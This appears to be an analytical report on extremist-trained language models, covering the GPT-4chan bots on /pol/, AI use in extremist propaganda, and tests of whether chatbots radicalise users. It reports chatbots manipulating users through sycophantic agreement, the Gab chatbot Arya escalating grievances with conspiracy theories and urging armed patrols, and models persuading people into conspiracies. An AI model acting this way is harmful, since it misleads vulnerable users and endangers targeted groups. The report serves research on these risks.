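**(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49**

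The estimate has hardly moved. A conspicuous harm, such as an openly organised harassment campaign, might have an 80% chance of producing a traceable report, and the same calculation then lowers the estimate to 17%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Kilcher's point is some evidence against large public harms and very little against small, scattered ones.

Nobody measured the effect on the board's readers. Kilcher told Vice that "nobody on 4chan was even a bit hurt", but he doesn't appear to have asked anyone. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, was also guessing when he said that the bots had "self-evidently" strengthened the board's echo chamber and that they might have pushed someone over the edge. Researchers might have been able to use the logs to measure the effect, for instance by comparing how threads developed after a bot's reply and after a similar reply from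 a person, but no such study seems to exist.

### A board that was already toxic

The numbers partly support Kilcher. /pol/ received 150,000 posts a day, so the bots' 30,000 posts, spread over a few days, equaled about five hours of ordinary traffic. Someone who had read /pol/ for years would have seen far more abuse from people than from his bots.

Not all of the bots' 30,000 posts were abusive. Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who posted as KCramer, tried the browser demonstration four times with harmless tweets and got a vile reply three times. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are too few for a reliable estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 95%. The threads on /pol/ would also have prompted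 worse replies than her tweets did, but some of the bots' posts were blank and so contained no abuse.

Still, the board was already harmful, so a small addition to it was a small harm. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that people have linked content on /pol/ to hate and violence online and offline. It also says the site keeps busier threads at the top of the board. GPT-4chan's replies in 7,000 threads could therefore have changed which human posts people saw, as well as adding more posts.

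### What exposure to hate speech does

Research on abuse written by people gives some idea of what such posts might do. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. In the surveys, people who often encountered hate speech tended to be less disturbed by it, and people who were less disturbed tended to be more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. In the experiment, participants whom the researchers had desensitised to hate speech were afterwards less sensitive to it and more prejudiced than a comparison group.

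The surveys can't show whether exposure or prejudice came first, since prejudiced people may seek out places where others talk like them. The experiment can, but it had only 76 people in two equal groups. A study of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.64 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large for a change in attitudes. Small studies that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. The result is a reason to take desensitisation seriously, but it's a poor basis for predicting how much a given number of posts would change anyone's attitudes.

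In 2019, Saha, Chandrasekharan and De Choudhury studied whether hateful speech causes distress, using six million Reddit comments from 174 college communities. They compared users who had been exposed to hateful speech with similar users who hadn't, and concluded that exposure led people to express more stress and that some users were more vulnerable than others. Matching users this way accounts only for differences the researchers could measure, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

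The most striking evidence on behaviour comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used social media. This link disappeared during major internet and Facebook outages. Outages are unrelated to local feeling about refugees, so the finding is hard to explain by hostile towns simply posting more. But outages also cut people off from their friends and from anyone organising an attack, so the effect can't be attributed to the posts alone.

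None of these studies used text from a language model, and none took place on /pol/. If desensitisation is real, it supports Kilcher's case for the posting but weakens his case for publishing the model. Regular readers of /pol/ had presumably lost most of their sensitivity before his bots arrived, so another few thousand slurs would have had little effect on them. People on an ordinary forum are less desensitised, and members of the targeted groups are more likely to come across the abuse there without looking for it. Vee similarly argues that the language of /pol/ is objectionable by design, but people normally have to go there to find it, whereas a downloadable model can produce it anywhere.

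### Whether other tools could have done the same

The claim about swear words is the weakest part of Kilcher's defence. Users argued for two days about whether they were dealing with a government team, and a program that posted random slurs from a list is unlikely to have had that effect. Kilcher himself was delighted that the model could follow the context of a thread and discuss events that happened after its training data ended.

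The unaltered GPT-J is a much better comparison. In the Middlebury tests, GPT-3 had already written convincing extremist threads when given a sample of forum posts in the prompt, so GPT-J might have done something similar on /pol/. It would have needed a suitable prompt each time, and some of its replies would have stopped sounding like a /pol/ user's. Nobody compared it directly with GPT-4chan, so how much the fine-tuning added is unknown.

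Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had explained the method, trained the model and published code for running it, which left much less work for a programmer who knew nothing about AI. Kilcher conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero", but doubted that it was significant. He said that writing the bots was the hard part, and that his way of posting was impossible on most websites because they require a login. Even 4chan had blocked him at one point.

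Both have a reasonable argument. The project took a specialist about three months, and the release saved others an unknown part of that time. This was a real help to an amateur in 2022, but it made little difference to anyone who could fine-tune GPT-J, since the archive and the original model were both free to download. Anyone who could already write a bot that gets past logins and blocks could do the part of the work that Kilcher considered harder.

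He also told Vice that GPT-4chan was a bad tool for targeted campaigns because it was hard to make it say anything specific. That would limit its use for propaganda more than for harassment, where an automated account only has to reply to everything a person posts with generic abuse. Arthur Holland Michel, an AI researcher who writes for the Red Cross, worried about the volume of posts. One person had produced 30,000 in a few days, and Michel asked what a coordinated team of twenty or a hundred might do. That depends on how many accounts the team could keep open, and the model doesn't help with that.

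One of Kilcher's defenders, a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that sharing a model violates nobody's rights and that whoever later uses it to hurt someone bears the whole responsibility. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, took the opposite view in Vice, comparing the release to throwing fuel cards over a prison wall and waiting for the first fire before admitting that it was a bad idea. They disagree about who is to blame, which doesn't affect how much damage the release did.

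### After the release

No one has publicly traced a later attack, harassment campaign or act of violence to GPT-4chan. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, lists the affair as a single incident with two reports, the Vice and Verge articles from June 2022, both about the original posting and release. Later accounts discuss what the model might do and name no new victim. For example, Gahntz (2023) writes in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* of harm the model "could" or "inevitably would" cause if left alone.

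The absence of documented harm from GPT-4chan is more informative after four years than it was in the first week, when Kilcher was already citing it. Many people heard about the model, and journalists would probably have reported any dramatic misuse. Quieter misuse would be almost impossible to trace, especially on a forum like /pol/, where a post written with a downloaded copy would look much like the other posts.

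The best-documented abuse of a named person in the GPT-4chan affair came from people rather than the model. After Oakden-Rayner criticised the project on Twitter, she received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

Hugging Face published its first content policy in August 2022. According to Gorwa and Veale, it set clear rules for comments but left models and datasets to public discussion, with no stated principles for judging them. A revision in June 2023 applied the same restrictions to everything on the site and banned content that promotes discrimination or hate speech. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Under those criteria, staff would consider Kilcher's posts on /pol/ when deciding whether to host the weights.

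## Whether such models make extremist propaganda more effective

GPT-4chan's posts on /pol/ were abusive but didn't recruit for anything, whereas propagandists want readers to join or support a cause. A model trained on extremist writing could help propagandists by making each piece cheaper to produce or more convincing. Good evidence shows that AI cuts the cost, but very little shows that it makes propaganda more convincing.

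### The work a text model saves

To win a supporter, propaganda has to be written in a language the reader knows, adapted to the reader's circumstances, distributed and believed. Language models are good at writing, translating and adapting text. They help much less with distribution, and their effect on belief is the hardest to establish.

Baele's handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* names time, material resources and skilled staff as the main limits on how much propaganda extremists can make. A model reduces the need for all three. CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* predicts that movements will use models mainly for their less important output. A group might reserve its official website for a small amount of human-made work and fill an unofficial Telegram channel with synthetic text.

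In 2014 and 2015 the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, relied on translators and foreign members to publish in several languages. A good general model can now translate such material in seconds, and training it on extremist writing wouldn't obviously improve the translation. A mainstream chatbot may refuse to translate a call to murder, but a model with its safeguards removed will do it.

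Adapting a message to one person took even more work. Millar (2026) describes how Islamic State recruiters in the early 2010s searched social media for isolated young men with grievances and then tried to persuade them in one-to-one conversations. A model can write a different appeal to each of a thousand people, but someone still has to find those people. Although Millar thinks machine learning can help with that too, it would take a different kind of system from one that writes forum posts.

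How far propaganda spreads depends on accounts, followers and what platforms allow, and downloading a model provides none of these. Training on extremist writing may even make a model's output harder to distribute. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) points out that many moderation systems look for obvious names and slogans, direct incitement or explicit propaganda, and that AI-made extremist content tends not to be blatant enough to trigger them. Text in the style of /pol/ would often trigger them, so a propagandist who wants to stay on a large platform may do better with a general model that writes politely.

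The total saving depends on how much of the work the model takes over:

**effort left = 1 − s + s/k**

If a model makes a share s of the work k times faster, the same people can produce 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as much. Suppose a small group spends 40% of its time on writing, translating and adapting, and a model makes all of this ten times faster. The group can then produce about 1.6 times as much, and even an infinitely fast model would only raise that to 1.7. A lone supporter who already has a busy channel and spends 90% of the time writing could produce about 5.3 times as much with the same tenfold speedup. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate that people who already have a way to distribute propaganda benefit most.

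### The survey of specialists

*Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2025) is the best test of whether a fine-tuned model can write convincing propaganda. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on genuine extremist text and had it write paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and posts in the style of an incel forum. They showed a random selection of the output, mixed with other texts, to academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of this kind of language.

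In the first task, the experts sorted texts by whether they came from the movement, without knowing that a machine had written some of them. They attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the Islamic State in 87% of their ratings, and the genuine paragraphs in 86%. In the second task, the researchers warned the experts that some texts were synthetic, but the experts still did only slightly better than random guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

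The 87% score on the first task shows mainly that the model got the genre right. The task was to identify whose propaganda a text was, and a model trained on Islamic State magazines will naturally write about the Islamic State's enemies and battles. The second task is better evidence, because people who study this language professionally were looking for fakes and mostly couldn't find them.

The researchers assessed the model and a human editor together. Longer texts needed more correction, which may be why the survey used paragraphs and posts. GPT-3 was also available only as a hosted service. These limitations matter little now, because people can download models that are far better than GPT-3 and keep long texts coherent. It is safe to assume that a fine-tuned open-weight model can write propaganda that passes for extremists' own writing.

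Imitation propaganda can pass for genuine without persuading anyone. An expert checks whether a paragraph sounds like the Islamic State, while a potential recruit has to find it true, exciting, or at least relevant to his own life. Most people who read a genuine Islamic State magazine are repelled by it. If one reader in 100,000 becomes a supporter after reading a genuine article, a perfect imitation should win over about the same share. Perfect imitation therefore gives a movement more propaganda of the same quality, and its effect depends on whether the movement was short of propaganda.

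Other research on fine-tuned models has the same gap. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on partisan Reddit discussions and had people rate how credible the output was and how well it matched the original rhetoric, but they didn't test whether it changed anyone's mind.

*LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*, a preprint on influence campaigns, comes closer to measuring persuasion. It tests short machine-written arguments that appeal to moral values most people share, and concludes that such arguments can push attitudes in an extremist direction. These appeals are almost the opposite of forum jargon. Fine-tuning on a forum teaches a model to sound like an insider, which should help keep existing members but may put off the outsiders a movement wants to recruit.

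### What extremists have been seen to make

In a series published by the research network VOX-Pol, Czerwinsky and Macdonald compared how four kinds of actor use AI: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks devoted to violence for its own sake. All four used AI to make or edit images and videos, but for different purposes. The series describes jihadist pictures of lions, horses and masked fighters. These pictures mostly avoid gore, which could trigger moderation, and human faces, which Salafi doctrine forbids depicting. Extreme-right users put mass murderers into cute or silly scenes, often adding the number of people each had killed. Some of these pictures got many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

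*Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that monitors extremism, describes a similar shift among younger jihadist supporters. It uses "Slop Jihad" for low-quality content made partly or wholly with generative AI. Much of this content inserts an ideologue or an attacker into an ordinary internet trend, such as a dance video, a fan-edit filter or a cartoon template. ISD considers this a fundamental change in how jihadist propaganda looks, but that doesn't show that more people watch it or believe it.

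Extremists mostly use the same AI tools as everyone else. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, lists general video apps with free or cheap versions, including Sora and Grok, as the source of mass-produced extremist material. In Germany, Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) found images and videos that were probably AI-made on far-right, Islamist and conspiracist Instagram accounts. The far-right account had 24,000 followers and the conspiracist one more than 410,000. Violence Prevention Network's monitors think such pictures help because they are quick and cheap to make, look professional, and can make a small group look like a significant movement. The follower counts don't show how many people followed the accounts because of the AI pictures.

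Earlier cases follow the same pattern. Baele and Brace selected five especially telling examples of AI propaganda from 2022 to 2024, four of which consisted of images, video or cloned voices. The fifth was GPT-4chan, made by a YouTuber rather than a recruiter, though Baele and Brace add that /pol/ users later shared text from racist versions of Meta's Llama model. One of the other four was a campaign promoting a preacher named Muhammad Qasim as a messianic figure. The hashtags it used drew over 540 million views on TikTok, but that figure covers everything posted under them, and networks of fake accounts had pushed the campaign.

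In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke followed Islamic State supporters over several years. The supporters began using AI images in about 2023. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one of them circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter, and others argued over whether their religion allowed it. Later videos blurred the presenter's face. Supporters also used chatbots to translate, often without saying so. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation article published in *Dawn*, Federico Borgonovo, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, called one of the videos with an AI presenter "quite good for an AI product" but average as propaganda. Its maker had assembled it from the Islamic State's own statements and bulletins, so people had written the words.

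The clearest example of jihadist text written by AI is rather weak. In June 2025 the Islamic State's Afghan branch told readers in an article in its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty. It soon retracted the claim, possibly because other jihadists had mocked it. A detection program rated one passage of the article as entirely machine-written. A companion piece had the same flat tone and suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas such as modest fashion. The magazine also included a bloody memoir of the battle of Mosul. Nothing suggests that the branch had trained its own model, and a model trained on its back issues would presumably have sounded more like the memoir.

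Hardly any of this material is text from a model trained on extremist writing. Part of the reason may be that generated text is harder to spot than generated images. Researchers also usually can't tell which model wrote a text. The published VOX-Pol comparison covers only images and video, so it doesn't measure how much text the same people produce. Still, supporters discuss their tools with one another, and the tools that Broekaert and Clarke describe in propaganda work are general-purpose ones.

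Lack of skill used to be a plausible explanation for why extremists make little use of such models. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, judged that a full "terrorist GPT" for radicalising and recruiting people needed more computing power and technical skill than most terrorists had. Fine-tuning has since become cheaper and easier, so lack of demand is now a better explanation. Young supporters want pictures and short videos, which general apps can make. Anyone who wants text can get it from a general model by putting a few examples in the prompt, as McGuffie and Newhouse showed in 2020.

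### Whether propaganda was ever scarce

The strongest argument against worrying about propaganda models is that extremists and their readers have never lacked propaganda. At its peak, the Islamic State could post 40,000 tweets in one day through a single app, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *AI-Driven Influence Operations*, and people wrote them. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of a terrorism research centre at West Point, surveyed 93 unofficial groups and outlets that support the Islamic State. The Dolma estimate implies well over a million extremist documents in one general collection of web text.

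Readers' attention is scarce. Someone who spends an hour a day in extremist channels won't spend ten just because the channels have ten times as many posts, and most other people avoid such channels. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued similarly in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that a larger supply of misinformation needn't mean that people consume more of it.

The argument is easier to judge with two groups of readers kept apart. Some would otherwise have read an older piece of propaganda, and others would have read none:

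**new supporters = R × c + D × (c − c₀)**

The number of supporters a model's output adds to a movement depends on how many readers would otherwise have read nothing from the movement, how many would have read an older piece instead, and how likely the new and old pieces each are to win a reader over. Suppose the output gets a million readers, 950,000 of whom would have read something similar anyway, and that old and new pieces each win over one reader in 100,000. The output would win over ten readers on average, but the 950,000 would add no supporters overall because the new text is no more persuasive than what it replaced. The other 50,000 would add half a supporter on average.

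The sceptics' argument is therefore strong where a model only adds volume, but weaker if it also brings in new readers or makes each reader more likely to be won over. Translation clearly can bring in new readers, since a person who reads only Tajik cannot read an archive in Arabic. Volume can also help to replace what platforms delete, and large numbers of posts can make an unpopular movement look popular, which tends to make its claims more credible. According to Millar, GNET researchers had already documented AI-made content circulating on dozens of platforms at once in subtly different versions.

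Tailoring messages to their readers might make extremist propaganda more persuasive. Broekaert and Clarke cite studies showing that AI can tailor ordinary political messages effectively and at scale, and they expect the Islamic State to try it. These findings may not carry over to extremism, because a jihadist recruiter has to persuade someone to break with family and law, and perhaps to die, which is much harder than slightly shifting a voter's view on taxes. One Russian propaganda site used AI to cover more topics and, PsyPost reports, lost no detectable persuasiveness among 880 American readers, but its articles imitated ordinary news.

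Using AI can also lower propaganda's credibility, which is a risk for movements that present themselves as the last refuge of authenticity. Baele notes that a cleric or jihadist poet who turns out to have used a chatbot loses authority, and that machine-made text suits outlets that want mass reach better than those that want intellectual influence. The religious objections to the AI newsreader illustrate the same problem.

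Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence so far that AI propaganda and translation have enlarged the Islamic State's audience, improved its recruitment or led to violence. They still think small gains could matter, because a handful of new supporters can be enough for an attack. This is a fair point even if, as in the example above, a million readers yield only half a supporter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) likewise expects AI to make propaganda and recruitment easier without transforming terrorism overnight.

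However, the reply supports concern about AI in general more than concern about extremist-trained models. Its strongest point is about translation, which general models do at least as well. Fine-tuning on extremist text mainly helps a model write like an insider, which is most useful for reaching readers who already spend time among insiders and have plenty of extremist material to read. Fine-tuning could still matter for a small movement with few capable writers, or for a new one whose jargon general models can't reproduce.

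### When broadcasts led to violence

Propaganda has sometimes moved large numbers of people to violence. The best-measured case is the radio station RTLM, which urged on the killers in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Hutu extremists led the genocide, in which soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared how well Rwandan villages could receive RTLM with the number of people later prosecuted for genocide crimes in each village. It used reception rather than actual listening because people who already hated Tutsi may have been keener to tune in. RTLM's signal travelled roughly in a straight line, so a hill between a village and the transmitter could block it. Two otherwise similar villages a short distance apart could therefore have had very different reception for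 reasons unrelated to their politics.

Villages with better reception had more killers. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the participation in the violence, to RTLM. The station also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, apparently because men who heard the broadcasts drew in others who hadn't. This indirect effect was larger than the effect on villages that received the signal.

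Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticizes the estimate for inferring the station's influence from where its signal was available. Many households had no radio, and those that had one could listen to something else. The number of prosecutions is also an imperfect measure of the number of killers, because local courts brought the cases years later and some villages may have pursued them more eagerly than others. This error would bias the estimate only if it varied with radio reception, but it makes a figure as exact as 51,000 hard to trust.

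An earlier study by Straus, *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), rejected the idea that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide. He examined who could hear the station, when it broadcast its worst incitement and what perpetrators told him in interviews, and concluded that radio mattered only in combination with a wider context of violence. His conclusion is compatible with the estimate of a 10% effect. If that estimate is right, about 90% of participation had other causes, and the effect of the broadcasts depended on an organised campaign of killing already under way.

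The effect of propaganda also depends on its audience. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that Nazi broadcasts encouraged antisemitic acts and denunciations most in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. More propaganda can therefore backfire if it reaches people who dislike the message, which is a risk for anyone trying to win over the general public with mass-produced text.

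A published text model shares some of the features that made the Rwandan radio station RTLM dangerous. It can produce dehumanising language about a minority at any hour and at little cost, and it can respond to the day's events if someone supplies the news. It may also reach places that a radio transmitter can't.

But a model doesn't come with an audience, and an anonymous account that posts its output has to build a reputation. The Rwandan radio station RTLM, by contrast, was popular, with familiar presenters and music, and listeners knew that powerful people backed it. During the genocide, its presenters could name targets and tell listeners where to find them, while militias and officials were on hand to organise the killing and there was little risk of punishment.

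A broadcast also reaches everyone at once. A man who hears a call to attack his neighbours knows that other men in the village have heard it too, and may expect them to join in, which makes it less frightening to go first. A model that writes a different message for each reader can't create this shared knowledge, because no reader knows what the others have received. Tailoring may therefore make a message more persuasive to one person but less effective at starting mob violence.

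Whether propaganda has a trusted voice and an armed following behind it depends on who uses the model. A government, a militia or a popular preacher could have both, and could then do great harm with machine-written scripts, though RTLM's presenters did great harm without a language model.

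## Whether conversation with a model can radicalise people

A chatbot talks to one person in private and adapts to what that person types, unlike a radio broadcast, which is the same for every listener. The main worry is that someone with a grievance will drift into extremism while talking to a program that keeps agreeing with them. Almost all the evidence comes from mainstream chatbots and one fringe chatbot, and no published experiment seems to have put people in conversation with a model trained on extremist writing.

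### How agreement could harden a grievance

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for ISD by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), describes the mechanism as a closed loop. A man who has lost his job might tell a chatbot that immigrants are to blame. The chatbot replies sympathetically and accepts the premise. He then makes a stronger claim, and the chatbot accepts that too and adds an argument he hadn't thought of. Nobody else sees the conversation, so no friend can laugh at the idea or ask how he knows it's true.

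Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times as likely to affirm what the user said as to criticise it. Most of what people tell a chatbot is presumably true or harmless, so much of that agreement was probably warranted. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model after concerns that it was validating negative emotions and reinforcing harmful beliefs.

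The danger is that a user takes the agreement for independent confirmation. Each agreeing reply then works like a new piece of evidence:

**new odds = old odds × (a/b)ⁿ**

Here a is the user's estimate of the chance that the chatbot would agree with a true claim, b is the user's estimate of the chance that it would agree with a false one, and n is the number of agreeing replies. Suppose the man gives his theory a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. Five agreeing replies multiply the odds by 32 and raise his confidence to 78%. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything, the true chances are equal, and he should have stayed at 10%.

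By this reasoning, an extremist-trained model should be less convincing than a mainstream chatbot. People who download a model because it was trained on a racist forum already expect it to produce racist views, so its agreement gives them little reason to be more confident in their own. A general assistant seems neutral, so its agreement seems to mean more. However, people don't discount biased sources as much as they should, and a model can also produce arguments that persuade regardless of their source.

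Unlike a chatbot user, a forum reader can stay silent for months, and the posts aren't about his own life. If he posts, other members may contradict or mock him, even on an extremist board. But a forum also offers company, status and the sense that many others think the same, which a chatbot can't offer unless it sends the user to a group. ISD expects chatbots to matter partly because its earlier research found one-to-one contact more relevant to radicalisation than broad exposure to violent extremist content. That research, from 2018, concerned contact with a person, and it is uncertain how much of a recruiter's influence a chatbot can reproduce.

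The number of users also matters. Allen (2025) recounts in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* that Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, made AI the theme of the annual report he sent to Parliament in July 2025. According to Dukić and colleagues, the report suggests that mainstream models may pose a greater risk than "terrorist chatbots" built to radicalise people. Lonely and angry people already use mainstream chatbots every day, but people have to seek out an extremist-trained model. Most who do probably have extremist sympathies already, so such a model has more opportunity to harden existing views than to create new ones.

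### How ten chatbots responded

Dukić and colleagues published the most detailed test of this mechanism in July 2026. They tested six general assistants, three companion apps that simulate a friend or partner, and Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

Two analysts played the user, covering three themes (antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants) and three phases of radicalisation. In the first phase, "priming", the user was curious or aggrieved but didn't yet hold extremist views. In the second he held them firmly, and in the third he wanted to act on them. Each analyst had a conversation of up to ten turns with every system for each combination of theme and phase, which produced 180 conversations and about 1,800 responses. The first two prompts in each conversation were fixed, and the analysts then adapted their questions to the replies.

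Both analysts scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and settled most disagreements by discussion. A response scored 4 if it clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility. Dukić and colleagues call a score of 4 or 5 "higher-risk".

| System | Type | Average risk | Higher-risk responses, out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
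| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (via Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

The choice of system mattered far more than the theme of the conversation. The nine mainstream systems together gave 54 higher-risk responses, or about 1 in 30. Arya alone gave three times as many, and 90% of its responses were higher-risk. The mainstream average was 1.6 or 1.7 for every theme.

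The analysts classed 97% of Arya's responses to merely curious users as active encouragement or escalation, compared with 60% for users who already held extremist views. With curious users, it often brought in conspiracy theories that they hadn't mentioned. Dukić and colleagues suggest that the extremist users' prompts were already so extreme that they left little room to escalate. Even so, curious users are the ones a slanted chatbot could most plausibly change.

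The most common fault in the higher-risk responses was support for a conspiracy theory, which appeared in 56% of them. Dukić and colleagues report that no system encouraged violence and that even Arya's responses argued strongly against it and recommended legal means. That finding should be read narrowly, because Slachmuijlder (2026), in *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, quotes a reply from Arya advising a user worried about migrant crime to arm his household and suggesting a patrol of trusted white men. Such advice moves a frightened person closer to a confrontation, even though it doesn't call for an attack on anyone.

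Arya is hosted by Gab and is not an open-weight model. The test can't separate the effect of any fine-tuning from that of standing instructions in the prompt. The only open-weight model tested was DeepSeek-R1, which gave two higher-risk responses. This doesn't show that extremist-trained models are safe, because its developer hadn't trained it to be extremist. A model fine-tuned on a far-right forum would probably respond more like Arya, though it might write less coherently.

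The companion apps gave higher-risk responses about 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the general assistants. But Nomi alone produced two-thirds of the companion apps' higher-risk responses, and Gemini, a general assistant, produced more than Replika and Character.ai combined. The sample included only three companion apps, so the gap may be due more to Nomi than to companion apps in general, and Dukić and colleagues urge caution about it.

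Emotional warmth doesn't seem to explain the higher-risk responses. ChatGPT acknowledged or affirmed the user's feelings in 43% of its responses and gave no higher-risk responses, while Nomi did so in only 16% and gave more higher-risk responses than any other mainstream system. A chatbot does harm when it agrees with a man about who is to blame for the loss of his job, but it can tell him that losing it must have hurt without agreeing about the blame.

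### Whether longer conversations are more dangerous

The average risk score of the nine mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the first turn to 2.1 at the tenth. Both scores are near the "low risk" mark of 2, but higher-risk responses also became more frequent in later turns. Nomi's score rose by 1.5, which accounts for about a third of the average increase, and in some conversations its responses rejected an extremist claim at the start and endorsed it by the end. The scores of the other eight systems rose by about 0.4 on average, though Claude's didn't rise at all.

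Dukić and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model's early objections may influence its replies less as the conversation grows longer, or the model may keep adjusting to what the user seems to want. The test's design leaves open a third explanation. The analysts pressed harder wherever they noticed a weak or inconsistent reply, so the later prompts may have been more difficult. A comparison group that began with the same difficult prompts would have separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of a long conversation.

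The safeguards also didn't get stronger as the user moved closer to action. The mainstream average was 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 when the user held extremist views and 1.7 when he wanted to act. In conversations about misogyny, several replies also pointed the user to influencers such as Andrew Tate or to communities of men who have sworn off women. Such replies can lead a user to the company of other people, which a chatbot can't provide itself.

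Ten turns is short compared with the thousands of messages that some people exchange with an AI companion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real logs, and its labels include one for replies that validate a user's violent feelings. Such replies are hard to judge, since a few words can determine whether a sympathetic reply to an angry person is good practice or a dangerous endorsement. In a check on 20 messages, the label for these replies matched the reference answer only 13 times, while the label for violent thoughts in the user's own messages matched 18 times.

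In the ISD test, researchers followed a script and graded what the systems wrote. No real users took part. As Slachmuijlder points out, the study evaluated responses, "not changes in human behaviour". This limitation applies to its favourable findings about Claude as well as its unfavourable findings about Arya.

### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has built a larger test called Elevate with the organisation Digital Public Square. Its makers, Windeler and Rice, explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that most earlier tests checked whether a chatbot would produce extremist material on request. Few covered long conversations or how a person's motivation develops.

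Elevate starts from messages that a vulnerable person might send, based on research into real cases. An AI system then plays that person in a conversation with the chatbot. A panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks whether the scenarios are realistic, and the makers compare automatic scoring with the judgments of human experts.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Rice in November 2026 about the foundation's tests of 11 chatbots. In some scenarios the user seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid pushing them further into an ideology, which is the most basic requirement.

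A chatbot fails a scenario when a majority of the judges fail it, so careful experts may disagree about a failure. Rice told Jankowicz that disagreement is unavoidable this far from an actual attack, because people don't agree on what harm looks like there. The failure rate depends partly on the majority rule, since requiring unanimity would have missed many borderline cases, while a majority counts some that a sizeable minority thought acceptable. Elevate's expert checks improve on the ISD test, but like that test it uses simulated users, so it can't measure whether a failed conversation would have changed a real person's mind.

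### What conversations do to beliefs

Experiments show that a short conversation with a model can change people's beliefs, even ones thought to be stubborn. The best-known result is encouraging, since the model reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated.

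Belief in the chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. About a quarter of the believers ended up doubting the theory more than they believed it. The effect was just as large two months later. This is evidence that argument can change conspiracy believers' minds, and it raises the question of whether a model can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

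Conversation with a model can radicalise people. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more favourably and trusted AI more afterwards.

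The standard version of GPT-4o had very similar effects, so removing the safeguards added little. This suggests that someone doesn't need a specially altered model to spread conspiracy theories. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a theory. But a propagandist would leave that instruction out, and a user in a closed loop may never have the second conversation.

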